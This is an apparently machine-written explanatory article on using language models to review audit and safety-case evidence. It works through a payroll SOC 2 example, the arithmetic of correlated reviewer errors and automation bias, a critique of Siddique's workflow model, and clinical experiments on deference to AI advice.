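# Risks of using language models to review the evidence behind safety and compliance audits

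## What an audit of safety or compliance evidence involves and where language models enter

In an audit of safety or compliance evidence, someone who did not produce the records examines them to decide whether a claim should be believed, such as that an infusion pump will not overdose a patient or that a cloud company keeps customers' data from unauthorised people. The general name for this work is assurance. Much of it is reading, and auditors now give part of that reading to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can search, summarise and criticise long documents. The models may help auditors catch more defects, but auditors may also come to defer to them or overlook the same things they do.

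### One file and the people who check it

Suppose a company runs payroll software in the cloud for a few hundred employers. Before those employers hand over salary and bank details, they want some proof of good security. In the United States, a common form of proof is a SOC 2 report. SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a family of examinations under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An accountant examines the company's controls, which are the routines that keep its data secure, available and private. The Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the contents of the fuller "type 2" report: a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls were well designed and worked throughout the period, and the auditor's opinion on those matters, together with the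 auditor's tests and their results.

One representative control in the file requires the payroll company to shut off employees' access when they leave. The standard wording, in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, lets each organisation set its own time limit. (FedRAMP is the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services its agencies use.) Suppose the company's limit is 24 hours and 240 employees left during the year.

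The company's own staff put together the file, which contains the access policy, the personnel department's list of leavers, the tickets in which an administrator recorded closing each account, and screenshots of the closed accounts. They know the system best, but they also have a strong reason to want a clean report. Some companies use a compliance tool to collect the records. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, these tools connect to a client's systems and pull the records into a dashboard, so the client doesn't have to submit dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets.

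The auditor then picks, say, 25 of the 240 leavers and compares each one's last day with the closing time on the ticket. The documents, records, test results and observations on which she bases her conclusion are called audit evidence. *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, sets rules for evidence in financial audits. SOC 2 work falls under AICPA standards, but the same ideas apply. There must be enough evidence, and it must be relevant and reliable. Gathering more evidence of the same poor kind does not make up for its quality. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence, so a query she runs herself on the account directory is better than the administrator's screenshot. An employee's word alone cannot establish that a control works. But auditors need not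 be experts in authenticating documents, so even a competent auditor can miss a plausible forgery.

Before the firm signs, a senior colleague who took no part in the tests, called an engagement quality reviewer, may review the engagement. He reads the working papers, the auditor's record of what she tested and found, and considers whether her main judgments are sound. For the leavers, he receives a sheet with 25 names, 25 pairs of dates and the words "no exceptions".

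An outsider may later look at that sheet too, because firms that issue SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a selection of finished engagements. When reviewers see warning signs such as unreasonably short timelines, they may pull several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical from client to client, the firm probably hasn't tailored its work to each client's risks. In some cases a subject expert then checks the peer reviewer's work.

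For audits of listed companies' accounts, the outsider is a PCAOB inspector. Inspectors read working papers and interview the audit team, but they have no direct access to the company's managers or its underlying books, according to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026). They report audit deficiencies, which are findings that an auditor's work fell short of the standards. In the most serious class, which the PCAOB labels Part I.A, the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Inspectors found such deficiencies in 20 per cent of the inspected audits by the four largest firms in the 2024 cycle, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). A deficiency is a fault in the audit, not necessarily in the thing audited. If the payroll auditor had tested two leavers instead of 25, her work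 would be deficient even if the company had closed every account within the hour.

### Why most reviewers see documents

Auditors rely on records partly because they often need to check past events. If an auditor wants to know whether an administrator closed an account last March, only records of it remain. Cost and access are also reasons. A peer reviewer comparing five engagements cannot log into five companies' systems, and has no authority to. Cloud companies generally hire and pay their own assessors, which saves taxpayers money, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*.

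FedRAMP has recently pushed assessors to look beyond documentation, which it advises can tell them what to inspect but cannot prove that a security measure exists or works. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), a set of rules launched in June, requires assessors to examine the measures themselves at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not simply review documentation or screenshots. This brings assessors closer to the system, but the government officials who later read their summaries still rely on a written account.

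A gap in the records can therefore pass through every layer of review. Suppose that the personnel list covers only employees, and that 18 contractors also finished their work during the year and kept their passwords. The auditor draws her sample from the list and finds no problems with any of the 25 accounts. Her colleague sees a tidy worksheet, and the peer reviewer sees a well-documented test designed for this client. AS 1105 already calls for auditors to test whether information produced by a company is complete as well as accurate. Comparing the personnel list with the full directory of accounts would have exposed the contractors, but someone has to think of doing it.

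### Assurance cases and defeaters

Where lives depend on a system, its makers often have to write out the reasoning that the payroll file leaves implicit. The result is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a top claim through sub-claims to evidence. When the claim is about safety, as with the infusion pump, the name is safety case. Recast in this form, the payroll company's argument might run over three levels:

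- **Top claim:** People who no longer work for the company cannot reach customers' payroll data.
  - **Sub-claim:** The company closes every leaver's account within 24 hours.
    - **Evidence:** the personnel list and the matching tickets.
  - **Sub-claim:** A closed account gives no access to payroll data.
    - **Evidence:** the results of attempts to sign in through closed accounts.

In air traffic control, a real case can exceed 500 pages, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Two parties normally review a case. The system's developer prepares and checks it, and a certification authority then accepts it if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning or weakness in the evidence. The authority's reviewers usually know far less about the system than the developers, who tend to write as if everyone shared their knowledge. Reviewers first have to find the argument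 in the documents, and Yu and colleagues describe how this work can lead them to comment superficially on presentation without examining the argument.

A reviewer should look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support. For example, a log entry showing that a contractor opened payroll records two months after her contract ended would rebut the top claim. An undercutting defeater is a fact that weakens the support for a claim without proving it false. One example is that the personnel list leaves out contractors. Somebody may have closed their accounts anyway, but the list no longer gives grounds to believe it. Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss in a file because they are often things missing from it.

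### The jobs a model can do

The US standards agency NIST divides the methods of assessing controls into examining, interviewing and testing. Auditors use language models mainly for examining, where the evidence is already text. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *How AI is transforming the audit*, auditors already use them to summarise contracts, draft memos and extract relevant facts from large volumes of supporting documents. More autonomous systems may soon fill in a working paper from a client's ledger, write to the bank for confirmation and compare the reply with the ledger.

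For the purpose of judging the risks, it helps to keep four jobs apart.

| Job | A request about the payroll file | What a wrong output looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and extracting passages | Copy out the closing time from every leaver's ticket | The model skips a ticket with an odd title, or supplies a time that appears nowhere in the file |
| Summarising | Reduce the 40-page access policy to one page | The summary lacks the clause that exempts contractors, so the policy seems to cover everyone |
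| Criticising | List the weaknesses in the evidence about leavers | The list dwells on blurred screenshots and contains nothing about contractors, or it includes a late closure that was in fact on time |
| Giving a verdict | Decide whether the control worked all year | The answer is yes, though the tickets cover only nine months |

A model that does the last of these jobs, grading or accepting another party's work, is called a model judge. In practice, one system may do all four jobs in sequence, and any error in the extraction then becomes part of the input to the verdict.

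The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, sorts faulty outputs into fabricated information, missing information, distorted meaning, faulty reasoning and inconsistency. Some of these are much harder to check for than others. An auditor can catch an invented closing time by opening the ticket. A missing ticket leaves no trace in the output, so the auditor has to go back to the source and repeat some of the search to discover it. A verdict without reasons is harder still to check, because the only full check is to repeat the review.

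Sometimes a model's output also determines which documents a person reads. In one of the FRC's worked examples, a tool scores every sales contract for risk and passes the high-scoring ones to the auditor for testing. Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract, so a person may never read a risky contract that received a low score.

### How reviewers and models go wrong together

Suppose the payroll auditor now gives a model the whole file and asks for problems with the leaver control. The model returns three. One is a real late closure. Another is a false alarm, because the model read 03/04 as 4 March when the date on the ticket was 3 April. The third correctly reports a missing signature on the policy, but none of the three concerns the contractors.

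Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough checking, or to discount what contradicts it. It can produce two kinds of mistake here. If the auditor would have thought of contractors by herself, but stops looking because the model's list seems thorough, she makes an omission error: she misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. If she writes up the misread date as a violation without opening the ticket, she makes a commission error, which is to act on wrong advice. (An omission error is the person's. The model's own failure to mention something is a fault in its output, and an alert auditor can still make it good.)

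The detection rate is the share of real defects that a reviewer finds. If a file contains five defects and an auditor finds two, her detection rate is 40 per cent. In an ordinary audit nobody knows the total number of defects, so researchers measure the rate by planting errors, known as seeded defects, and counting how many the reviewer reports. They also need to count false alarms separately, because a reviewer who objected to every page would have a perfect detection rate but be of no use.

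A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same defects as the first. Suppose an auditor and a model each miss three defects in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss about nine defects in a hundred. If both work from the personnel list and are weak at noticing what a list leaves out, they will miss the same defects, and the share missed by both could approach thirty in a hundred. Two reviewers' errors are correlated when they fall on the same items more often than expected from their separate error rates.

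The order of work may also matter. In a model-first review, the person sees the model's findings before examining the evidence, as the auditor did when she began from the three problems. In an independent review, she and the model would each review the leaver file separately, and she would write down her own findings before comparing them with the model's. Independent review takes her longer because she still has to do all the reading.

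### Hopes and fears

The most obvious potential benefit of a language model is that it could check every item instead of a sample. Suppose that six of the 240 employees kept their access too long. A random sample of 25 will miss all six about 51 per cent of the time, so even an auditor who makes no mistakes has about an even chance of reporting no problems. A model could compare all 240 pairs of dates. AS 1105 already allows auditors to examine every item, and lists procedures that can be automated effectively as one suitable case. However, the FRC cautions that testing a whole population can give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing. Even so, a model that missed half of the late closures would find three of the six on average.

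Advocates also expect language models to make reviews more consistent, since a model can apply the same question to the 240th ticket as to the first, and faster. A survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy suggests that speed is mostly what audit firms want from new technology. Advocates argue that speed will also improve audits, because an auditor who spends less time copying dates can spend more time checking who is missing from the list.

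That argument would fail at its last step if the auditor deferred to the model. She would still save time, but a fluent, orderly list of findings would convince her that the questions had already been asked. This would cause harm only if she could have seen the problem unaided, and examining the evidence before seeing the model's list might preserve that ability.

Another risk is that the auditor and the model share blind spots, which can happen even if the auditor does not defer to the model. An auditor working alone and diligently may still miss the contractors, as the model does, because both started from the document the company gave them. Adding another model is one possible answer. The FRC suggests that different models may have different capabilities and biases, so one can notice what another missed. How much they differ has to be measured, and if their errors largely coincide, three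 clean reviews of the payroll file may be worth little more than one.

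## How two reviewers' errors combine: the theory

Suppose an audit file contains 100 defects, of which an auditor misses 30 and a language model misses 20. They review the file separately and merge their lists, so the result omits a defect only if both miss it. If the auditor is as likely to find the 20 defects the model missed as any others, she misses 30 per cent of them, which is 6. Together they then find 94 defects, compared with the 70 she would have found alone.

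The two reviewers' errors are often not independent. A defect the model missed may be hard to find, in which case the auditor is also less likely than usual to find it. Or she may have read the model's list first and stopped looking. Simple arithmetic covers both cases, and we can use it to work out when the pair does worse than the auditor alone.

### Joint misses

Write m₁ for the auditor's miss rate (0.3) and m₂ for the model's (0.2). The share of defects that both miss is:

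joint misses = m₁·m₂ + φ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

The product m₁·m₂ is the joint miss rate when the errors are independent. The coefficient φ (phi) is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, "the auditor missed it" and "the model missed it". It is zero when the misses are independent, positive when they tend to coincide, and negative when they tend to fall on different defects. The square root puts the correlation on the scale of the miss rates. In the example, it is √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.183. With φ = 0.4, the second term adds 0.073, and the joint misses rise from 6 to about 13.

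Thirteen is more than double six, but it is also less than half of the 30 defects that the auditor misses by herself. Correlation eats into the benefit of a second list without ever turning it into a loss. In the worst case the auditor misses everything that the model misses, and the merged list still lacks only the model's 20. (This happens when φ is about 0.76. It can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal.)

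*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that review code written by other AI systems. Without an outside specification, both systems work from the same code, so the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. If they also come from the same model family, they share training data, and their joint miss rate should approach that of a single reviewer. This argument is structural, and the size of φ still has to be measured. The argument also applies to the payroll audit, where both reviewers start from the same incomplete personnel list.

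### Why separate work does not guarantee separate errors

Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, because some defects are harder to find than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out the consequences for finding software faults in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, and their mathematics applies equally to audit files.

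Suppose that 50 of the 100 defects are plain mistakes, such as a wrong date, and the other 50 are omissions, such as the missing contractors. The auditor misses 10 per cent of the mistakes and 50 per cent of the omissions, while the model misses 4 per cent of the mistakes and 36 per cent of the omissions. Their overall miss rates are still 30 and 20 per cent, and their errors are independent within each kind of defect. Yet they both miss about 9 defects instead of 6, and nearly all of these are omissions (50 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 9). This happens because a defect that the model missed is more likely to be an omission, which the auditor is also more likely to miss.

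If the model's strengths were reversed, it would miss 36 per cent of the mistakes and only 4 per cent of the omissions. Its overall miss rate would be the same, but the pair would miss about 3 defects, fewer than if their errors were independent. An audit firm that chooses a model by its average detection rate could therefore choose the wrong one.

Littlewood and his co-authors found a hint of this effect in data from a railway signalling experiment. Psychologists had seeded eight faults in each of two programs, then had some participants check the programs and others test them. In one program, a single check missed 44 per cent of the faults on average and a single test missed 49 per cent. If these misses were independent, one check and one test together would miss 21.7 per cent, but the fault-by-fault figures gave 17.9 per cent. Ninety-four per cent of the testers but only 15 per cent of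 the checkers missed one fault, while 81 per cent of the checkers and 28 per cent of the testers missed another. Two checks would have missed 25.3 per cent, so adding a test to a check helped more than adding a second check, even though tests were slightly worse on average. In the other program, one check and one test together missed 19.9 per cent, slightly more than the 19.4 per cent expected under independence but still fewer than the 23.5 per cent that two checks would have missed. Eight faults per program are too few to settle much, but the results illustrate that adding a different kind of reviewer can help more than adding another good one of the same kind.

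The classic test of assumed independence also comes from software. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical systems safer with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voting routine takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same anti-missile program from one specification. The students were told not to discuss it with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

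Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

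The students had not copied one another, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, because it had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. Some parts of the problem were hard in a way that misled several people. For example, a program can check whether three radar points lie on a line by measuring the angle between them, and more than one student remembered that the angle may be zero but forgot that it may also be 180 degrees. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that others shared.

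Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the result, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Knight and Leveson had tested one small application and rejected only one assumption. They wrote in the original paper that N-version programming might still work, but less well than the theory of independent failures predicted.

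A repetition with AI systems supports them on both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests came from five agent systems and used three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting among three programs removes failures that occur in only one of them, but not those that two share. It still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 tests, and the worst trio failed on 419.

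These experiments concern programs that compute answers, and reviewers who search for defects may behave differently. A majority vote also needs two correct programs out of three, while a merged list of defects needs only one reviewer to notice each problem. In both cases, though, working separately does not guarantee independent errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write in *Design Diversity* that diversity does improve reliability, but they knew of no practical way to judge how often two diverse programs will fail together except by testing them extensively as a pair. By the same reasoning, an audit firm cannot use separate scores for its staff and its model to work out how often both will miss the same defect. It has to test both on the same seeded files.

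### When the auditor reads the model's list first

The joint-miss formula describes independent review, but in a model-first review, the auditor's chance of reporting a defect depends on whether the model has flagged it. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) encountered this problem in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, a study of software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. They first treated the person and the machine as two parallel detectors, then judged this assumption unsafe because people may not work as the designers intend. Their more general model gives the person two miss rates, one for cases where the machine succeeded and one for cases where it failed.

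For the 100 defects, let a be the share of the model's true findings that the auditor accepts, and d the share of the model's misses that she finds herself. The team then misses:

80(1 − a) + 20(1 − d)

If she accepts every true finding, the team misses only 20(1 − d) defects. That is 6 if d is 0.7, her normal detection rate, and 20 if d is 0 and she adds nothing. So even if she defers completely to this model, the team misses fewer defects than the 30 she would miss alone.

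The earlier example of correlated errors, with 13 joint misses, corresponds to a d of about one third. A deferring auditor with the same d would produce the same total, so a low d alone does not show whether the auditor could not see the defects or gave up looking for them. A different model might help in the first case, and a different order of work in the second. Only a comparison with people who reviewed the same defects unaided can separate the two. Where researchers have made that comparison, people do seem to defer to the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), for instance, reports that people with AI help did worse than people without it on all 23 items that the AI got wrong.

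The simplest case in which the team does worse than the auditor alone is when the model is weak. Suppose the model finds only 60 of the 100 defects and the auditor, reassured by its list, finds a tenth of the rest. The team misses 40 × 0.9 = 36 defects, six more than she would have missed without help. To break even, she would have to find a quarter of what the model missed, far below her normal 70 per cent. Such a model therefore does harm only if it also stops her from doing most of her own searching. If she accepts all true findings, a model that misses no more than she does cannot make the result worse.

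A good model can still do harm if the auditor dismisses its true findings. With the model that finds 80 and d = 0.1, the team starts with 18 misses, and if she wrongly rejects more than 12 of the 80 true findings, the team misses more than she would alone. Strigini and his colleagues concluded that if people overlook or reject some correct prompts, designers cannot improve the machine enough to bring the miss rate below the rate at which people miss correctly prompted cases. In their numerical example, which uses invented but realistic figures, readers fail to recall 14 per cent of patients with easily detected cancers even when the machine has marked the right feature. Cutting the machine's misses on the easy cases to a tenth of their previous level therefore lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent. The same improvement on the difficult cases, which are a tenth of the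 total, lowers it to 17.1 per cent, because readers depend on the machine much more for those cases.

Too little time can also make the team miss defects, and false alarms make this worse. Suppose the good model returns 200 items, of which 80 are real defects and 120 are false alarms. Because the tool is fast, the auditor's manager gives her only enough time to check 150 items and none to search for herself. If the real defects are spread evenly through the list, she confirms 60 of them. The team misses the 20 she didn't reach and the 20 the model didn't find, 40 in all.

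A verdict can mislead the auditor in a different way from a list of defects. Suppose she starts with even odds that the leaver control worked all year, then reads a tidy worksheet that is four times as likely to exist if the control worked as if it didn't. She should now be 80 per cent confident. The model has read the same worksheet and also concludes that the control worked. If she counts this as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and becomes 94 per cent confident, although the verdict added no new information. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that it can make a person with AI help less accurate than the person alone, and that under some conditions a more capable AI makes the team less accurate. Neither could happen if the person allowed correctly for the overlap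 between the AI's evidence and their own.

### The effective number of reviewers

A firm might respond by asking several models for a verdict. The benefit again depends on how often the models err on the same cases, and statisticians express it as an effective number of reviewers.

Suppose that n models each rate the strength of a safety case, that their ratings are equally reliable, and that every pair of errors has the correlation ρ (rho). If the errors were independent, averaging the ratings would divide the error variance by n. Correlation makes the variance of the average larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because the shared part of the error does not cancel out. The panel is therefore as good as this many independent reviewers:

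effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models with ρ = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones, and ten are worth about 1.8. The number never reaches 2, however many models the firm adds, because the formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such ceilings and found them "remarkably low". The example is realistic, since Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent ones.

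The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated, which is only roughly true of a real panel. The same panel can also have different effective numbers for different tasks, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) shows by estimating both the right label and the spread of human opinion. The formula applies to averages and votes, so it can be a poor guide to a merged list of defects. If four models overlook the contractors and a fifth notices them, a majority vote discards the finding, while a merged list keeps it. Auditors should therefore care mostly about joint misses when they want several models to look for defects, and about the effective number when they want a verdict.

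### Siddique's comparison of four workflows

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) is the most complete attempt to combine deference, correlation and time pressure in one model for safety work. It covers hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone before a certifier reviews their work. The running example is a humanoid robot that cares for elderly people at home. Siddique uses "competence shadow" to mean the narrowing of an engineer's thinking after she reads an AI-generated analysis, and attributes it to four mechanisms.

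The AI's list influences which hazards the engineer considers. If it covers collisions and mechanical failures, she may never think about how a person with dementia would react to the robot. She also spends most of her effort verifying what is on the list, because that task has a clear end, unlike an open-ended search. When she does find a hazard that the AI left out, she doubts herself and sometimes drops it. Finally, managers see the AI finish a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule.

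Siddique gives each mechanism a number. Framing leaves 80 per cent of the possible hazards within the engineer's view, checking leaves 30 per cent of her effort for searching, and self-doubt leaves 70 per cent of her own discoveries in the final analysis. Multiplied together, these leave her with 16.8 per cent of her ability to find hazards the AI missed. Cutting the schedule from 40 hours to 24 multiplies this by 0.6, leaving about 10 per cent. In this model, a person alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65 per cent.

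The paper compares four workflows. In the formulas below, h is the person's detection rate (0.85), m is the model's (0.65), and k is the number of people.

| Workflow | Order of work | Share of hazards found | Siddique's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-first | The model drafts the analysis, and people review it | m + (1 − m)·[1 − (1 − s·t·h)^k] | 68% |
| Independent | People and model work separately, and a lead analyst merges the findings | 1 − b − (1 − r)·(1 − h)^k·(1 − m) | 88% |
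| Model as clerk | People do the analysis, and the model handles formatting and cross-references | h·(1 − e) | 84% |
| Person-first | One person completes an analysis, and the model then looks for gaps | h + (1 − h)·a·(1 − c)·m | 90% |

In the model-first formula, s = 0.168 is what remains after the three mental mechanisms, and t = 0.6 is what remains after the schedule is shortened. In the independent workflow, r = 0.3 is the correlation between reviewers, and b = 0.12 is the share of hazards in everyone's blind spot. The clerk's share, e = 0.015, is the proportion of hazards lost because real analysis slips into the clerical work. In the person-first workflow, a = 0.7 is the share of the model's true additions that the engineer accepts, and c = 0.3 measures how far her draft narrows the model's search.

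With one reviewer, the model-first formula is the same as the deference calculation. The AI misses 35 hazards in a hundred, and the reviewer finds 8.6 per cent of those (0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85), which leaves 32 missed. This looks alarming next to the 15 that a person misses unaided, and Siddique concludes that the same tool can improve or degrade an analysis depending on how people use it.

The direction of that argument is plausible, but the numbers deserve little weight. Siddique calls the parameters illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven, because the independent workflow has three people and the model-first workflow has one. Using three reviewers in the model-first formula raises its result from 68 to 73 per cent, while using one person in the independent formula lowers its result from 88 to 84 per cent, just below the unaided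 baseline.

That last figure cannot be right, because a merged list includes everything the person found and so cannot be shorter than her own. The error is in the formula, which adds shared blind spots on top of the person's ordinary misses. With one person and a model that finds nothing, it gives 77.5 per cent instead of the baseline of 85. By the same formula, the model contributes almost nothing to the 88 per cent, since three people with a model that finds nothing would find 87.8 per cent, and the real model raises this to 87.9.

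Siddique's paper also contains arithmetic slips. Siddique writes that model-first review with one reviewer matches the unaided person once the model finds 74 per cent of the hazards, but the paper's equation and values give 84 per cent, which is harder to meet. With three reviewers the threshold is 80 per cent. For a clerk workflow in which the boundary between clerical and real work breaks down more often, Siddique gives 80 per cent, but the paper's formula gives 79.

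How time is treated matters more than any of these. Siddique's definitions allow for a shorter schedule in the independent and person-first workflows, but the published formulas for those workflows leave it out. The next table compares all the workflows with one person in each, first with the full schedule and then with the same 40 per cent cut. It uses Siddique's assumption that a person's own detection rate falls in proportion to the time lost.

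| Workflow | Siddique's result | One person, full time | One person, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| Model-first | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Independent | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Model as clerk | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Person-first | 90% | 90% | 67% |

On the full schedule, model-first review finds 70 per cent of defects and person-first review finds 90. On the shorter schedule the difference disappears. Person-first review depends on the engineer's own analysis, so it finds far fewer defects when she has to rush, while model-first review hardly changes because she was contributing so little. If managers will cut the hours whatever happens, model-first review should be compared with a hurried person working alone, who finds 51 per cent, and by that comparison it is an improvement. Siddique argues that managers would cut less time from independent work because the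 need for it is easier to see, but this is a guess. Assuming that the defects found fall in proportion to time is probably too harsh as well, because reviewers tend to find the easy ones early and the last hours usually yield the least.

The model leaves out false alarms. Siddique measures quality as the share of real hazards found, and the model-first formula assumes that people keep every real hazard the AI finds. A tool that also reported many false hazards would score as well as a precise one that found the same real hazards, even though the engineer would have to spend time sorting through them.

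The central claim would hold even if the assumed parameters were far off, but only while the model is the weaker reviewer. With the full schedule and an AI that finds 65 per cent, a single reviewer would have to keep about two thirds of her ability to find what it missed, instead of the assumed 17 per cent, before model-first review matched her unaided work. With an AI that finds 90 per cent, model-first review beats the 85 per cent baseline even if she finds nothing further. For the auditor and model at the start, who find 70 and 80 defects, Siddique's assumptions about deference and time leave about 19 undetected, compared with the 30 she misses alone.

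## Experiments on people who rely on decision aids, including auditors

Whether a language model improves an audit depends heavily on how often the auditor accepts the model's correct findings and catches the defects it misses. Researchers can measure both by giving people advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. Most of the recent experiments with language models have studied physicians. The experiments on auditors mostly involve older or imaginary systems, and they test something different, namely whether auditors ignore sound advice.

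### Following wrong advice

Research on automation bias began in aviation and later spread to medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed the grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

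When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8 per cent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent.

That experiment did not use a language model. The review raises the concern that people defer more to fluent, confident prose than to a bare grade, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

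*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

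Three physicians who did not know which group had received which advice then scored the reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

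The harm from each wrong recommendation was probably greater than these averages suggest. The second group also received three sound recommendations, and if those cases went as well as in the first group, the flawed ones lowered scores by about 28 points each. Also, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no comparison group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below baseline.

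Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question on their own, then saw the answer from CORA, a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, with 37 physicians improving and one getting worse.

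Those averages combine very different situations. The published counts make it possible to separate the 736 decisions by who was right at the start.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians' accuracy fell from 52 per cent (48 of 92) to 34 per cent (31 of 92) when CORA was wrong, and rose from 73 to 90 per cent when it was right. CORA was right on seven questions in eight, so the gains easily outweighed the losses. At these rates, the physicians would have done better without CORA only if it had been wrong almost half the time, and they would presumably have grown warier of it well before then.

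The bottom row shows correlated errors. If the physicians and CORA had erred independently, both would have been wrong on about 27 decisions. They were both wrong on 44, even though the physicians had answered before seeing anything from CORA. The correlation is mild (φ ≈ 0.15), but the second look did not correct the answer in any of those 44 cases.

Chanda and colleagues also found that the citations made a large difference to whether physicians followed CORA's advice. When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 if they thought none did. They also accepted correct advice more often when the citations seemed supportive (77 per cent of the time, against 34). There were few cases of wrong advice, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so other differences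 between the questions may explain part of the gap.

Still, the likely mechanism should worry auditors, because they would normally ask for a citation. A passage can be about the right disease without establishing the diagnosis. In the payroll audit, a model might conclude that the company closed every leaver's account and cite the access policy. An auditor who opens the policy will find a genuine, relevant document that sets the 24-hour limit, but no evidence that anyone kept to it.

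The total harm from wrong advice also depends on how often the advice is wrong, and researchers who plant errors usually plant many. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a much lower error rate, in which pathologists used a model that analyses images of lung tissue. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. That is about one harmful adoption for every ten wrong predictions, compared with 17 harmful adoptions for 92 wrong predictions among the dermatologists.

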